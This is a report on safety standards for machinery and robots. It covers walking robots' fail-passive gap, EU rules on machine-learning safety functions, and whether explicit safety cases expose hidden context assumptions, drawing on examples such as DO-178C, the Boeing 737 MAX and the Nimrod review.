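Standards such as ISO 13849 assume that removing power leads to a safe state. An ordinary machine stops and stays still when it loses power, but a two-legged walking robot falls over because it has to keep controlling its motors to stay upright. Ding and colleagues, who work for Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap".

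In one work cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot carried small cubes between two stations. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, which measured about 3 m by 1.5 m, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If someone interrupted the light curtain or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and remain standing. Only the stop was unusual, because the cell did not have to interpret what people were doing.

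Ding and colleagues compared this with a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop, which cuts the power with two contactors. The figures in the table are dangerous failures per hour.

| Part of the emergency stop | Conventional machine | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that someone has pressed the button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can calculate it with the same method |
| Deciding to stop | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | Engineers can calculate it with the same method |
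| Stopping the machine | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Unknown |
| Whole safety function | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, which meets PL e | Unknown |

The robot's stop depends on its maker's balancing software, which runs on a computer with no safety rating. Ding and colleagues also installed an industrial controller on that computer to receive the stop command. This gave the command a standard route to the balancing software but did not make the software or the computer more dependable, so they do not claim that the whole cell meets PL e.

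The right way to stop depends on the robot's posture. The robot can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to complete the step before it can stand still. The fastest stop is not always the safest, because stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall.

This also affects where the light curtain has to be. Ding and colleagues estimate that it can take 1.1 seconds from the interruption of the light curtain until the robot stands still, of which up to 1 second is the robot's own stop. With the walking speed from ISO 13855, the distance between the curtain and the robot must be at least

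1,600 mm/s × 1.1 s = 1,760 mm

before any supplements. That is more than the shorter side of the cell. If the robot is walking towards the person, the distance has to be greater still, which is why Ding and colleagues limit the robot's route and speed.

To test what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller, the researchers interrupted the connection in four different ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, but twelve trials are too few to show that falls are rare. A robot that fell in 22% of its stops would still complete twelve trials without falling about 5% of the time. The slowest stop took 1.3 seconds, longer than the estimated 1.1 seconds, possibly because detecting a lost connection takes time.

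Existing stop categories don't fit this robot well either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare its stop to Category 1, in which a machine brakes under control and then loses power. But the robot can lose power safely only if something else holds it up or it first moves into a position it can't fall from.

A manufacturer could instead keep people at a distance greater than the robot's height. That would protect them if the robot fell, without relying on the balancing software, but it would give up much of the benefit of a robot that can work next to people.

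### The standard for walking robots

Three existing standards come close to covering such robots, but each has an important gap. According to the proposal for a new standard, on the website of the British manufacturing association MTA, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

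The new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. This includes robots that balance on wheels as well as those with legs. In mid-2026, ISO was consulting its members on a committee draft. A second part will cover integrating the robots into a workplace.

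The target for publishing the standard is around May 2028, according to A3's standards director, Carole Franklin, in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the project, which ISO approved in May 2025. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a European version is also planned, though it would not automatically bring a presumption of conformity.

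China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and an official said the total for the year should exceed 100,000 (Global Times, *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, 2026). The new standard will not cover humanoid robots in homes or other places outside industry. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research paid less attention to standards than to physical safety, and that the adaptation of important standards lagged behind the technology.

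### Machines that keep learning and machines that have stopped

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for some machines that use machine learning. Manufacturers must involve a notified body if a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation uses this phrase instead of "artificial intelligence".

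The law also deals with what happens after a machine is sold. Adler and Klaes quote a 2021 draft that required the manufacturer's risk assessment to include risks that appear later because of the machine's "evolving and autonomous behavior". The adopted text also mentions self-evolving machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy. *Embodied AI* (2025) cites an analysis in which Tobias Mahler describes this wording as an attempt to make the Regulation fit for future technology.

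Many trained systems do not evolve after they are sold. The developers of the saw's camera might train and test the software, then freeze it so that every customer gets the tested version. Wolny and colleagues conclude that the wording covers only systems that continue to learn in use, which excludes a system like this one. Several of them work for German authorities, which gives their interpretation weight, but it is not a court ruling.

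It makes sense to treat software that keeps learning differently, because it may no longer be the version that the developers tested. But frozen software can become unsafe too. For example, if a workshop introduces gloves in a new colour, the camera may have more trouble recognising hands.

The wording also excludes situation-specific safety functions that programmers write by hand. A robot that steers around people using hand-written rules does not use machine learning, however much judgement the task requires. The special rules therefore depend on how the machine acquires its behaviour, and they may not cover a function that is very sensitive to its surroundings.

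Frozen systems must still meet the Regulation's general requirements, including an assessment of foreseeable risks. A camera that detects people is subject to the same assessment rules as a light barrier. Wolny and colleagues point out that a frozen system may therefore need an outside assessment only because no harmonised standard for it exists.

### The AI Act and machinery after July 2026

The EU's AI Act was originally going to impose further requirements on some of these frozen systems. It treated an AI system in a machine as high-risk if the system was a safety component and machinery law required an outside assessment (Wolny and colleagues, 2025). A system could meet both conditions even if it no longer learned. Developers of high-risk systems would have had to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle, control data quality and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

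The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this arrangement. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The explanatory page *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the law moves machinery to a different section of an AI Act annex to avoid overlaps. As a result, the full high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

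The European Commission instead has to add these requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The requirements include the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Both could help reveal that a context assumption, such as the one about gloves, no longer holds.

EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganisation of duties and says its effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the relevant requirements those standards cover. The law firm Steptoe says a high-risk AI system does not by itself trigger an outside assessment if product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards.

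The requirements for the saw's frozen software depend on which systems the delegated acts cover. If the acts follow the AI Act, detailed requirements for data and monitoring could apply to the software. If the Commission applies the acts only to self-evolving behaviour, only the general machinery requirements will apply.

### Why machine builders rarely write safety cases

In 2025, Wolny and colleagues still described safety cases as the exception in machinery manufacturing. They noted that ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 do not address safety cases, and neither does ISO/IEC TS 22440, which covers AI and functional safety. They also found no detailed example of a safety case for AI in machinery, although ExamAI had recommended the approach. Adler also co-wrote the 2025 paper, so it does not independently confirm what he and Klaes found in 2022.

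A German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, is an exception. It makes safety cases a central part of developing autonomous systems and also applies to machinery.

Adler and Klaes speculate about three possible reasons for the general neglect. Less may be at stake than in industries such as aviation, the systems may be less complex, and manufacturers may have had less need to use AI for safety-critical functions. All three are plausible for a press or a robot behind a fence, but a walking robot's complexity and the saw's need for trained software already make them less convincing.

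The presumption of conformity may be a fourth reason, because a machine builder that already has it would do extra work on a safety case for no obvious legal benefit. Carmakers, who get no such presumption from ISO 26262, write safety cases much more often.

### Have such assumptions caused accidents?

None of the papers by Adler and Klaes, Wolny and colleagues, or Ding and colleagues describes an injury caused by a situation-specific safety function whose assumption about its context failed.

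Older robot accidents involved much simpler protection. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) describes the death of Robert Williams at a Ford factory in 1979. He had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand when a still-active one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him. In Japan in 1981, the maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened, then accidentally activated the robot. In the United States in 1984, an operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, bypassing the gate that would have stopped the robot, and its back end crushed him.

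The fences in the 1981 and 1984 accidents also depended on the context assumption that people would enter through the gate. So even a simple safety function can fail to protect someone if its designers misjudge how people will behave. A robot that detected people anywhere within its reach might have saved both men, which is a strong argument for making protection more responsive to its surroundings.

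The argument that situation-specific functions in machinery bring new dangers thus rests on analysis. These papers document no accidents, but that is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because manufacturers still use many of the most demanding functions as assistance functions or in trials. An accident inside a factory is also less likely to become public than a robotaxi crash on a city street.

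## How can a product comply when an assumption behind the standard no longer holds?

An auditor assessing a machine against IEC 61508 examines the documents and results the standard requires, called work products, such as the hazard analysis, the safety requirements and the test reports. The auditor can check that each one exists, that competent people prepared it and that it agrees with the others. But as Adler and Klaes point out, nobody has written down why these work products together show that the machine is safe. The standard leaves that argument implicit. This causes no trouble as long as the argument is sound for the machine in question, but if one of its assumptions fails for a new kind of machine, the auditor has no document that states the assumption.

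Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, use the term "implicit safety case" for when engineers follow an established process and produce test results, analyses and inspection reports, but don't clearly document why these matter for the particular system. They admit that the term contradicts itself, since a safety case has to be documented, but use it because the reasoning exists in people's minds. An engineer who has worked on presses for thirty years could probably explain why a light barrier protects the operator, but might struggle to explain why a robot that steers around people is safe, even with an equally complete set of documents.

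### The unwritten argument for a light barrier

The argument for a light barrier on a press can be reconstructed as five claims. No standard sets it out in this form.

| Claim | Work product | Unwritten reason why the work product is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard:** the engineers know how the press can hurt someone | Hazard analysis | The press has one opening and one dangerous movement |
| **Response:** the specified response prevents the injury whenever it is needed | Safety requirements, including the distance from the beam to the press | A press at rest cannot crush a hand, whatever brought the hand there |
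| **Hardware:** the parts seldom fail | Integrity level and failure calculation | Manufacturers know how often such parts fail |
| **Software:** the program does what the requirements state | Development records and test reports | The beam is either intact or broken, so testers can try nearly everything |
| **Installation:** the customer gets what the engineers tested | Validation report and instructions | The press stays in one place and changes little |

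The conclusion follows in four steps:

1. The hardware seldom fails and the software is correct, so the press almost always does what the requirements state.
2. The customer gets what the engineers tested, so this is also true in the customer's workshop.
3. The specified response prevents the injury whenever it is needed, so the press almost never crushes a hand.
4. The engineers know how the press can hurt someone, so no other serious hazard remains and the press is acceptably safe.

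The third step is to conclude that if the machine meets its requirements, people won't get hurt. For the press, this is so obvious that hardly anyone would think to write it down. The conclusion holds even in situations that the engineers never considered and no document mentions. For example, the press stops if a visitor reaches in to retrieve a dropped phone.

### The same work products for a robot that steers

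Suppose the manufacturer of the yard robot prepares the same five sets of documents. The hazard analysis identifies a collision with a person as the main hazard. The requirements state that the robot must predict where people are going and steer around them with at least 1 m of clearance. The failure calculation meets SIL 2, the developers have used the techniques recommended for that level, and the robot passes 400 test scenarios. The manufacturer then demonstrates it in a yard like the customer's. All the calculations and tests assume that people move at walking pace, because nobody thought of bicyclists.

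| Step | Light barrier | Evading robot |
|---|---|---|
| The machine almost always does what the requirements state | Follows | Follows, if the tests covered enough of the software's behaviour |
| This is also true at the customer's site | Follows | Follows, if the site resembles the test yard |
| Therefore people almost never get hurt | Follows, because stopping is always the right response | **No longer follows**, because the specified manoeuvre is right only in situations that match its assumptions |
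| No other serious hazard remains, so the machine is acceptably safe | Follows | Has lost its support |

Every work product is still in place. The auditor can trace each requirement to a test and each test to a result without finding a contradiction, because all the documents leave out the same thing.

The standard may also require a technique for finding context assumptions, and the auditor can then confirm that the manufacturer used it. Adler and Klaes distinguish this check from assessing whether the technique produced a complete list of assumptions for this robot in this yard, which depends on the technique's concrete results. Burton and colleagues similarly held in 2026 that following the prescribed process is no longer enough as complexity grows.

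An auditor may still notice the omission. IEC 61508 does not stop auditors from asking about bicycles, and one who cycles to work might do so. But the outcome then depends on what the auditor happens to think of, and another auditor with the same documents could approve the robot in good faith.

### Recovering the argument from an aviation standard

Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, spent several years trying to write out the implicit argument of DO-178C, the standard developers follow to get approval for software on commercial aircraft. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had a very good record. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway noted in 2013 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. But the standard gave little or no explanation of how its objectives made software safe. Holloway argued that without knowing why it had worked, one could not easily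 predict whether it would keep working.

Others had made partial attempts. The MITRE Corporation had turned DO-178B into a diagram of claims that followed the standard's chapters. Its top claim was that the developer had taken DO-178B into account, which restated the checklist without explaining why following it leads to safe software. Researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ had examined some of the testing objectives to find out when a mathematical proof could replace a test.

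In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) published a full reconstruction of the standard's argument, in work sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their rules were to keep to the standard's wording wherever possible, speculate as little as possible about its reasons, and finish the reconstruction before judging the argument. The last rule was meant to keep them from writing the argument they would have liked to find.

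DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, which has no objectives. Holloway first expected each objective to correspond to a claim, but this turned out to be too simple. In his preliminary sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, only 21 belonged to the main argument that the software is correct. Another 14 supplied context, and 36 gave reasons for confidence in the argument. One of those 36 requires tests that exercise every statement in the program. A program can be correct even if the tests skipped some statements, but there is less reason to believe it is.

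#### Correct software and safe software

At Level D, the reconstructed main argument has two premises. The first is that the software requirements properly reflect what the aircraft's designers asked of the software, and the second is that the finished program satisfies those requirements. The conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.

Both premises are about correctness but the conclusion is about safety, so the argument works only if a separate safety process has given the software the right requirements and reviews any new ones that arise during development. Holloway had to infer this assumption from the text. He and Graydon accept that it holds where developers build aircraft software under that process, but not in general. They also remark that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of the assumption.

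They also note that if the requirements overlook a known hazard, developers can follow DO-178C and correctly implement requirements that are themselves bad. DO-178C alone would therefore not serve an industry well if its software developers write their own requirements. Holloway and Graydon ask whether even aviation can keep the two processes separate as software takes over more functions and becomes more closely connected to the rest of the aircraft.

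Under DO-178C, documents are supposed to be complete, but Holloway and Graydon found no objective that directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete. The yard robot's requirements are incomplete.

#### Reasons that nobody could recover

In many places, Holloway and Graydon could find no reason for what the standard requires. At Level D, developers must show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can each be traced to their origin. Neither the standard nor its supporting document explains why this is enough. Holloway and Graydon had decided not to guess, so they could only write that it is sufficient for Level D. At Level C, developers must also show that the software requirements can be verified, and neither document explains why this isn't needed at Level D.

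The committee that wrote DO-178C tried to write a comprehensive rationale. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about the specific reasons. The two concluded that such reasons are difficult, and perhaps often impossible, to recover later.

If committee members supported the same objective for different reasons, there may be no single implicit argument to recover. This complicates Adler and Klaes's account, which assumes that one exists and only needs writing down. A change in technology could then undermine one member's reason but not another's, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the standard still works.

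#### What stayed uncertain

Holloway and Graydon call it plausible that their reconstruction captures the standard's argument correctly, but they do not claim that it is the only possible one or the best. A former FAA chief scientist for software reviewed the early versions, and nobody at their public presentations expressed strong doubts about its accuracy.

They were less certain whether the argument is good enough. The main argument seemed generally adequate, but they could not judge the supporting arguments without documents from a real project. Their study therefore found no fatal gap in DO-178C, but it did not rule one out. As a next step, they suggested building a complete case for a realistic product.

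They also suggest that the missing reasons may help explain why applicants notice differences between assessors. The evidence is anecdotal, but one would expect such differences if each assessor had to supply the reasoning from experience. The findings may not apply equally to IEC 61508, which covers hardware and hazard analysis as well as software.

### A second unwritten argument in EU law

A machine builder in the EU often relies on two unwritten arguments. The first is that a product that meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements, and the second is that a product that meets the legal requirements is safe. Wolny and colleagues looked for the second argument in the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act and found no structured version of it. Neither the articles nor the introductory recitals justify the assumption that the legal requirements are complete.

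The connection between standards and the law is better documented, but only partly. Every harmonised standard must now contain an Annex Z, which lists the sections of the law that each section of the standard addresses, so an auditor can look up which legal requirements the clauses on control systems address. Wolny and colleagues object that the annex does not clearly trace the broad legal requirements to the detailed technical ones. They add that the Commission's requests to the standardisation organisations do not specify how detailed the standards must be.

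It may be unfair to expect legislators to supply an engineering argument, since they deliberately leave the details to standards. But its absence matters because of the presumption of conformity. The presumption saves work for an ordinary press, but when a robot violates one of the standard's assumptions, it removes an occasion when someone might have had to explain why the standard was still good enough.

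### Small steps and slow revision

An assessor would probably notice that the old reasoning no longer applied if a manufacturer went straight from a fixed emergency stop to a robot that weaves through a crowd, but products usually change more gradually. The table shows six versions of an imaginary warehouse vehicle.

| Version | What the safety function does | What it newly relies on |
|---|---|---|
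| 1 | Brakes when something enters a fixed zone | A maximum speed for people |
| 2 | Uses a shorter zone when driving slowly | A correct measurement of its own speed |
| 3 | Uses a narrower zone in the aisles | Correct knowledge of where it is |
| 4 | Slows down for people nearby and stops only if they get too close | A correct measurement of their distance |
| 5 | Moves sideways within its lane to keep its distance | Correct detection of what is beside it |
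| 6 | Leaves its lane to pass people | A correct prediction of what everyone nearby will do |

Each version resembles the one before it, and the manufacturer can reuse most of the documents. An assessor who approved version 4 has good reason to focus on what changed in version 5. There is also no clear point at which the safety function stops being simple, so people could disagree about whether version 3, 4 or 5 still qualifies.

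A calculation with invented numbers shows how small changes can add up. Suppose that each new version adds two context assumptions, that each assumption holds at 99% of customers' sites, and that the assumptions are independent of one another. The share of sites at which all the added assumptions hold is then:

- after one new version: 0.99² ≈ 98%
- after ten new versions: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Someone who compares each version only with its predecessor sees a loss of about two percentage points each time and can miss that nearly one site in five now violates at least one of the assumptions added since the original.

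Meanwhile, the standard may hardly change. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears on schedule, the second will have been current for more than sixteen years. Aviation took even longer to replace DO-178B, which appeared in December 1992. DO-178C followed in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Its committee had instructions to stay compatible with DO-178B unless there was a good reason not to, so it updated the standard rather than rewriting it.

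Slow revision also has advantages. Manufacturers can plan around a stable standard, and assessors gain experience with it. DO-178B's long record is evidence that its objectives worked for the software of that period, but much weaker evidence that they work for software that does something new.

### The pilots that Boeing assumed

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a modified product can pass certification on an old assumption. It was derived from an earlier 737 but had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this partly with a software function called MCAS, which it added to an existing system for adjusting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS pushed the nose down when either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high,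 MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed this analysis after two fatal crashes. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counteract it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
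- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight control systems on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be. In 2016, when Boeing revised MCAS to improve handling at low speeds, pilots tried it in a simulator again and the classification stayed the same.

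In its simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might have caused the movement. In a real aircraft, the same sensor fault also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. An airline crew would therefore have to recognise several problems at once, rather than the single one presented to the test pilots.

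On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading of this kind activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly every movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same problem, eventually switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. On 10 March 2019, after MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, the crew also appears to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again, and 157 people died in the crash.

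The three crews responded in different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews experienced. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyse the pilots' actions, so its findings do not fully explain the crashes. Training and the design of MCAS can also affect whether a crew recovers.

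Unlike a robot that has to choose a path, MCAS made a simple movement. The context assumption that failed was about the pilots who had to correct it, much like the driver on whom ISO 26262 relies. But the certification documents had the same weakness as the yard robot's. A reviewer could find a hazard assessment, a simulator test and a classification that agreed with one another, but the conclusion held only if pilots facing many alarms would react like pilots dealing with a single fault.

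The assumption was also written down. FAA guidance stated that "the pilot will take immediate action", so anyone could have questioned it. Specialists had already questioned the general approach. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that engineers had no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that they needed better ways to validate assumptions about human responses. The guidance that let manufacturers assume an appropriate response dated from 1988 and was still in place in 2019. A written assumption can be checked, but someone still has to test it under realistic conditions.

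The NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers consider the effect of all the alerts that could accompany a failure. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and then to re-examine the assumptions its guidance already permitted.

### Gaps that engineers did notice

Such gaps do not always stay hidden. Automotive engineers noticed what ISO 26262 left out and wrote ISO 21448 to deal with it. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 included a statement of its own limits. Adler and Klaes use this case as an example, and they do not suggest that anyone needed a safety case to discover the gap in ISO 26262.

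Some failures are easier to notice than others. If a car brakes hard for a bridge, the driver feels it immediately, and a carmaker with many thousands of cars on the road will soon hear about it. A walking robot that falls over without power is also hard to overlook. The yard robot's gap is harder to notice because the robot can work for months without meeting a bicyclist at the wrong moment, and every uneventful day makes the manufacturer more confident.

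The car industry also put a lot of effort into looking for an answer. Adler and Klaes describe a series of German research projects on automated driving, in which most of the country's carmakers and suppliers took part. In one of them, Pegasus, the partners treated their whole framework of tests and simulations as a way to produce evidence for a safety argument, which they developed alongside it. Adler and Klaes found only a few comparable projects in smart manufacturing.

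## Does an explicit safety argument find such gaps?

Adler and Klaes want manufacturers to write a safety case, which would put the missing reasoning on paper. The yard robot's developers would have to explain why a robot that meets its requirements almost never hurts anyone. If they are careful, they will write that the specified manoeuvre is right in every situation the robot meets, provided that everything in the yard moves at walking pace or slower. An employee who cycles to work could immediately object that bicycles move faster than that.

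Less careful developers might argue that the manoeuvre is safe because the robot passed 400 tests. That argument is also explicit, but it leaves the same assumption unstated. A safety case therefore helps only if someone asks what each step depends on.

### Where a reviewer can object

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a method that marks the points in a safety case where developers need to give a justification. The doubt at each point can be about the context, the evidence or the inference.

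| What the reviewer doubts | Question about the yard robot |
|---|---|
| Context | Does everything in the yard really move at walking pace? |
| Evidence | Do the 400 test scenarios resemble this customer's yard? |
| Inference | If the robot keeps 1 m away from everyone it has detected, is everyone safe? |

The developers answer such questions in a separate confidence argument to avoid mixing claims about the robot with claims about the safety argument.

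Burton and Herd applied the method to software that recognises pedestrians. They found that developers can describe the possible inputs only in words, and may not know about some relevant characteristics of pedestrians or their surroundings. In slides for a talk, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, Burton (2023) asks whether people agree on what counts as a pedestrian. By making the argument, Burton and Herd found that they could not specify what they were asking the software to do. One remedy they suggest is a simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not. Another is to restrict where the system operates.

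### Matching a supplier's guarantees to a manufacturer's demands

The manufacturer buys many of the robot's parts, and the assumptions behind a bought component can be as hard to see as those behind a standard. Adler and Klaes therefore favour modular safety cases, in which each component has its own case with a guarantee and a list of demands. In their example, a component reports whether a worker is in a certain area. Its supplier guarantees a correct report as long as the incoming data are free of certain errors, so the safety case for the component that supplies the data has to guarantee the absence of those errors. If no component can meet a demand, it becomes a restriction on how customers may use the machine, as with the infrared camera.

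An invented example for the yard robot shows how the matching could work. The robot's path planner needs information from a detector that the manufacturer buys from a supplier:

| The path planner demands | The detector's supplier guarantees | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| The position of every moving object within 10 m | The position of every person on foot within 10 m | No, because bicyclists are missing |
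| A new position at least every 0.1 seconds | A new position every 0.05 seconds | Yes |
| An error of at most 0.2 m | An error of at most 0.1 m with a clean lens | Only if somebody keeps the lens clean |

Someone who has never seen the yard could find the mismatch in the first row by comparing the two lists. But the mismatch is there only because the planner's developers wrote "every moving object". If they had written "every person", the lists would agree and nobody would notice the bicyclists.

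A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is a way to put such a module into practice. Its core is a formalised safety case linked to the models behind it, such as the hazard and risk assessment, the system's architecture and the fault trees that trace how errors spread between components. A reviewer who doubts an assumption can follow the links back to the analysis that produced it. Developers can also add arguments for why the list of assumptions is complete. Researchers in the DEIS project worked on DDIs that a machine can evaluate while it is running. Adler and Klaes left most methods of this kind out of their proposal because many were at an early stage.

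### A trial on an experimental vehicle

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, outlined a safety case for an experimental autonomous vehicle in order to find out what was missing. They worked down from claims about the vehicle and its social context to claims about its subsystems, and up from the evidence that existing techniques could provide, to find gaps where the two did not meet.

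One gap concerned the vehicle's purpose. Developers often try out a technology before deciding what to use it for, but they cannot judge how far they need to trust a component until they know that use. A vehicle that becomes a key part of a city's transport system has to meet stricter requirements than a prototype. The open yard poses a similar problem, since the missing information there is also about the surroundings.

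Another gap concerned mathematical checks on image recognition. Some techniques can prove that small changes to a particular image will not change how the software classifies it, but somebody still has to choose the images and decide what counts as small, and nobody can list all the images a vehicle will encounter. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that these techniques provide little confidence. They also analysed the code of a widely used vision program and found ordinary programming errors, such as memory leaks and possible divisions by zero.

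The trial shows that a safety case can organise a search for gaps, but not that the team found the gaps because of it. The team also reviewed the literature and studied its industrial partners' development processes, and the programming errors were found by analysing code. No second team searched the same vehicle for gaps without using a safety case.

### Did the safety cases in ISO 26262 expose its gap?

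The car industry can serve as a test because ISO 26262 has required a safety case since its first edition in 2011. If writing a safety case reliably exposed the limits of a standard, carmakers could have discovered that ISO 26262 leaves out hazards that arise without a malfunction. Adler and Klaes give no example of this, and the preliminary version of ISO 21448 did not appear until 2019.

One explanation is that ISO 26262 requires only a limited kind of safety case. According to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024), the safety case must compile the work products from the whole safety life cycle. A developer can do that without explaining why those work products are enough. MITRE's diagram of DO-178B had a similar weakness.

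Whether a safety argument reveals the gap also depends on its top claim. A carmaker could argue completely and correctly that its car poses no unreasonable risk from malfunctions, even if the car brakes for bridges when every component is working. If the carmaker instead claims that the car is acceptably safe for its intended use, it has to divide the claim into at least two parts, one about malfunctions and one about everything else. It would then notice that ISO 26262 provides no evidence for the second part. UL 4600 calls for the broader claim, and according to Wolny and colleagues, a manufacturer can use compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as parts of the argument for it.

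The history of ISO 26262 is therefore only weak evidence against explicit arguments in general. It is stronger evidence that requiring a document called a safety case won't reveal much by itself.

### How good is the evidence for safety cases?

Wolny and colleagues recommend safety cases but concede that the empirical evidence for their value "is weak". They say the same is true of many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments would be laborious and costly. This explains the lack of evidence but does not show that safety cases work. Evidence is also lacking for the alternative, the techniques in IEC 61508. Ladkin found no demonstrated link between them and the quality of the resulting software.

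A rough calculation supports their point about cost. Suppose researchers give teams the same robot description, which leaves out the bicyclists. Half the teams write a safety case and the other half follow a checklist. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second would notice the omission, the experiment needs about 40 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few research budgets would pay for 80 teams of safety engineers.

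Researchers could learn more from real safety cases, but they seldom see them. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) notes that those who propose new methods for machine learning often do not publish a complete case. Safety cases can also be very long, and a preliminary one for a system that monitors airport ground traffic ran to 200 pages. People usually write them by hand, which Sivakumar and colleagues describe as expensive and error-prone, and have to revise them whenever the system changes. Wagner and Carlan warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety.

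The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had treated it largely as paperwork, because they assumed that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe anyway. He also concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk. The review is therefore evidence that a safety case can be worthless, but Haddon-Cave did not reject the method.

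Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the aim of showing that a system is safe. People with that aim tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. The yard robot's developers, for example, could fill many pages with successful tests involving pedestrians, and each further success would make them less inclined to ask who else uses the yard.

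### Writing down the counter-arguments

Supporters of safety cases have responded by including counter-arguments, called defeaters, which record why a claim could be false or a reasoning step could fail. The notation that Robin Bloomfield and colleagues use can already record doubts and rebuttals. Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby later made the search for defeaters central to an approach they call Assurance 2.0.

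The yard robot's safety case might include these defeaters:

| Claim | Defeater | What the developers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot predicts where people will be | Somebody in the yard may move faster than walking pace | They film the yard for two weeks and count bicyclists |
| The robot keeps 1 m away from everyone | Somebody may be hidden behind a lorry | They make the robot slow down next to parked lorries |
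| The tests resemble the customer's yard | The test yard had no slopes | They have no answer yet |

An auditor can see from the table that the third doubt is still open. If a safety case for such a robot contained no defeaters, the auditor would have reason to suspect that nobody had looked for any.

Defeaters work well against confirmation bias because someone has the job of finding fault. They help less against ignorance, since engineers who have never thought of bicyclists will not write the first row. Sivakumar and colleagues also found that researchers use terms such as "doubt", "defeater" and "uncertainty" inconsistently and have no agreed classification of what can go wrong in an argument. Existing methods may therefore miss whole kinds of weakness.

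Reviewers with different knowledge can help. Burton and Herd argue that the deepest kind of ignorance can be resolved only from outside the system's perspective, by someone who knows other things about the system and its surroundings. For the robot, that person might be the yard's gatekeeper.

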